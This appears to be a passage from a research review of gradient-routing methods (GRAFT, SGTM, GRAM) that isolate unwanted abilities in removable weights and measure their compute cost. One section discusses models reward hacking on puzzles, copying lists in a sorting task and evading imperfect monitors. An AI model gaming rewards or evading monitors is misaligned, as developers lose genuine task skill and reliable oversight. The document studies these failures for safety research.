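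Fine-tuning on retain data can repair the model after removal, but Cloud and colleagues noticed that it improved performance on forget data as well as retain data. A developer should therefore test for unwanted abilities both before and after the repair.

### Anchor updates in GRAFT

GRAFT's anchor updates train the kept adapter while the removable one is off. About 6% of attempts at the arithmetic puzzles were anchors. Ward and colleagues repeated the experiment without them and found no significant difference. After deletion, the 8-billion-parameter model trained without anchors solved 77.8% of puzzles and hacked on 0.4% of attempts, compared with 79.2% and 1.6% with anchors.

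Anchors mattered much more in the six small tasks. Without anchors, performance on the wanted task fell almost to zero in two of the six and below the starting model's level in another. Ward and colleagues suspect that the puzzle model would also need anchors if it trained for longer. Consistent with that, it trained for only 200 steps, compared with 500 to 2,000 for the small tasks.

However, the small tasks don't isolate co-adaptation. Their anchors were attempts at the same task and made up 20% of all attempts, so removing them also took away direct practice at what the test measured. In a related version, Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors themselves might explain the improvement on the wanted task. This matters less for the puzzles, where the anchors were programming problems and training on those alone improved puzzle-solving only slightly.

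Good anchors may be hard to find, since a developer who could easily identify tasks with no way to cheat would have less need for GRAFT. A few bad examples among the anchors do little harm in supervised fine-tuning, where the dataset is fixed. But in reinforcement learning, a hack that earns a reward during an anchor attempt makes the kept weights more likely to produce it again, and later attempts can reinforce it further. Ward and colleagues suggest using easier tasks that people can check as anchors.

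Even with anchors, deleting the removable adapter sometimes reduced useful skill. After deletion, the puzzle-trained model got slightly better at programming problems in the same format as the puzzles. In four other formats, where the adapter had barely affected hacking, deletion lowered performance by 3 to 7 percentage points. Either the adapter had learned something useful or the kept weights had come to depend on it, and a short repair run might have shown which.

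### When hacking crowds out the task

None of these remedies helps if the model never practices the wanted skill, as in the harder sorting task, where it copied every list. Ward and colleagues had removed the instruction that marked the prompts where copying earned no reward. The only remaining sign of those prompts was that the largest number came first, and the model did not pick up on it.

GRAFT does not change rewards, which is an advantage when a monitor has blind spots but a problem here, because a penalty would at least reduce the reward for copying on some prompts. A developer with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing. This would make sense if one monitor were reliable enough that the model would gain little by evading it.

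### The measured price

The table measures the damage to the rest of the model as the share of another model's training that would have been enough to match the routed model after deletion. At 50%, half the compute has effectively been wasted. The figures for the Spanish test and for earlier gradient routing are rougher because they come from unfinished training runs.

| Method and test data | Comparison model | Training needed to match |
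|---|---|---|
| SGTM, general Wikipedia articles | Unfiltered | 94–95% |
| SGTM, medicine, chemistry and earth science | Unfiltered | 62% |
| SGTM, English stories, 1% of Spanish unlabeled | Filtered with the same labels | About 80% |
| Earlier gradient routing, Wikipedia | Weakly filtered | About 20% |
| GRAM, general children's stories | Unfiltered | 94% |
| GRAM, general text, half of the labels missing | Unfiltered | 96% |
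| DEMix, general children's stories | Unfiltered | 25% |

Shilov and colleagues give SGTM's penalty on general articles as 5% in some places and 6% in others, for the same comparison with an unfiltered model. The penalty is about 14% compared with the weakly filtered model, which used the compute saved on biology to train on other articles. That was equivalent to an extra 10% of training on general knowledge.

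Filtering doesn't always preserve general performance better, though. In GRAM's test with half of the labels missing, a filter with complete labels scored 0.92 on general text, below GRAM's 0.96. Roland and colleagues think this is because training on the restricted papers also helps a model with general text.

One commenter on Cloud and colleagues' work was unsure whether methods like gradient routing could ever take less than ten times the compute of ordinary training, but thought absorption was probably crucial. The doubt was reasonable at the time, because the earlier style of routing took about five times as much compute as filtering in the Wikipedia test, and the ERA story model wrote broken sentences. A compute penalty of 5% or 6% is far below tenfold, and GRAM also stayed close to filtering on general text at 5 billion parameters, with complete labels. These results don't establish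 how large the penalty would be for a frontier model or for a harmful subject that overlaps heavily with a useful one.

The four modules in the 800-million-parameter GRAM model also increase the number of parameters a developer has to store by about a quarter. Roland and colleagues warn that frontier developers may not want the extra engineering complexity.

### Absorbing more harm can mean losing more skill

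In the invented corpus of one million documents, 991,000 have no label, and only 1,000 of those are harmful. If the component is on for all the unlabeled documents, it trains on 990 harmless documents for every harmful one. Letting unlabeled text update the component more freely gives it a better chance of absorbing what the model learns from the unlabeled harmful documents, but deleting the component may then remove more ordinary learning too.

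SGTM's results suggest that loss would be greatest in medicine, chemistry and earth science. Its penalty in those fields was 38%, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. Some of this penalty is intended, since a medical article may contain biology that the developer wants to remove. The rest is lost knowledge of useful medicine or chemistry, and the measurement can't separate the two.

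Moving more harmless documents into the retain pool would protect ordinary skills, but any harmful document that gets in too would train the kept weights while the component is off. A random 10% of the unlabeled documents would include about 100 of the 1,000 missed harmful documents. The pool therefore has to come from documents that a classifier is confident are harmless, which are likely to be the ones least like the forget data. Most documents on ordinary virology and medicine would be left out, although those subjects need protection most.

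A smaller component has less room for both useful and harmful learning. Very small modules were enough in GRAM's half-labeled test, but a developer with a lot more harmful data might need larger ones and lose more useful learning when removing them.
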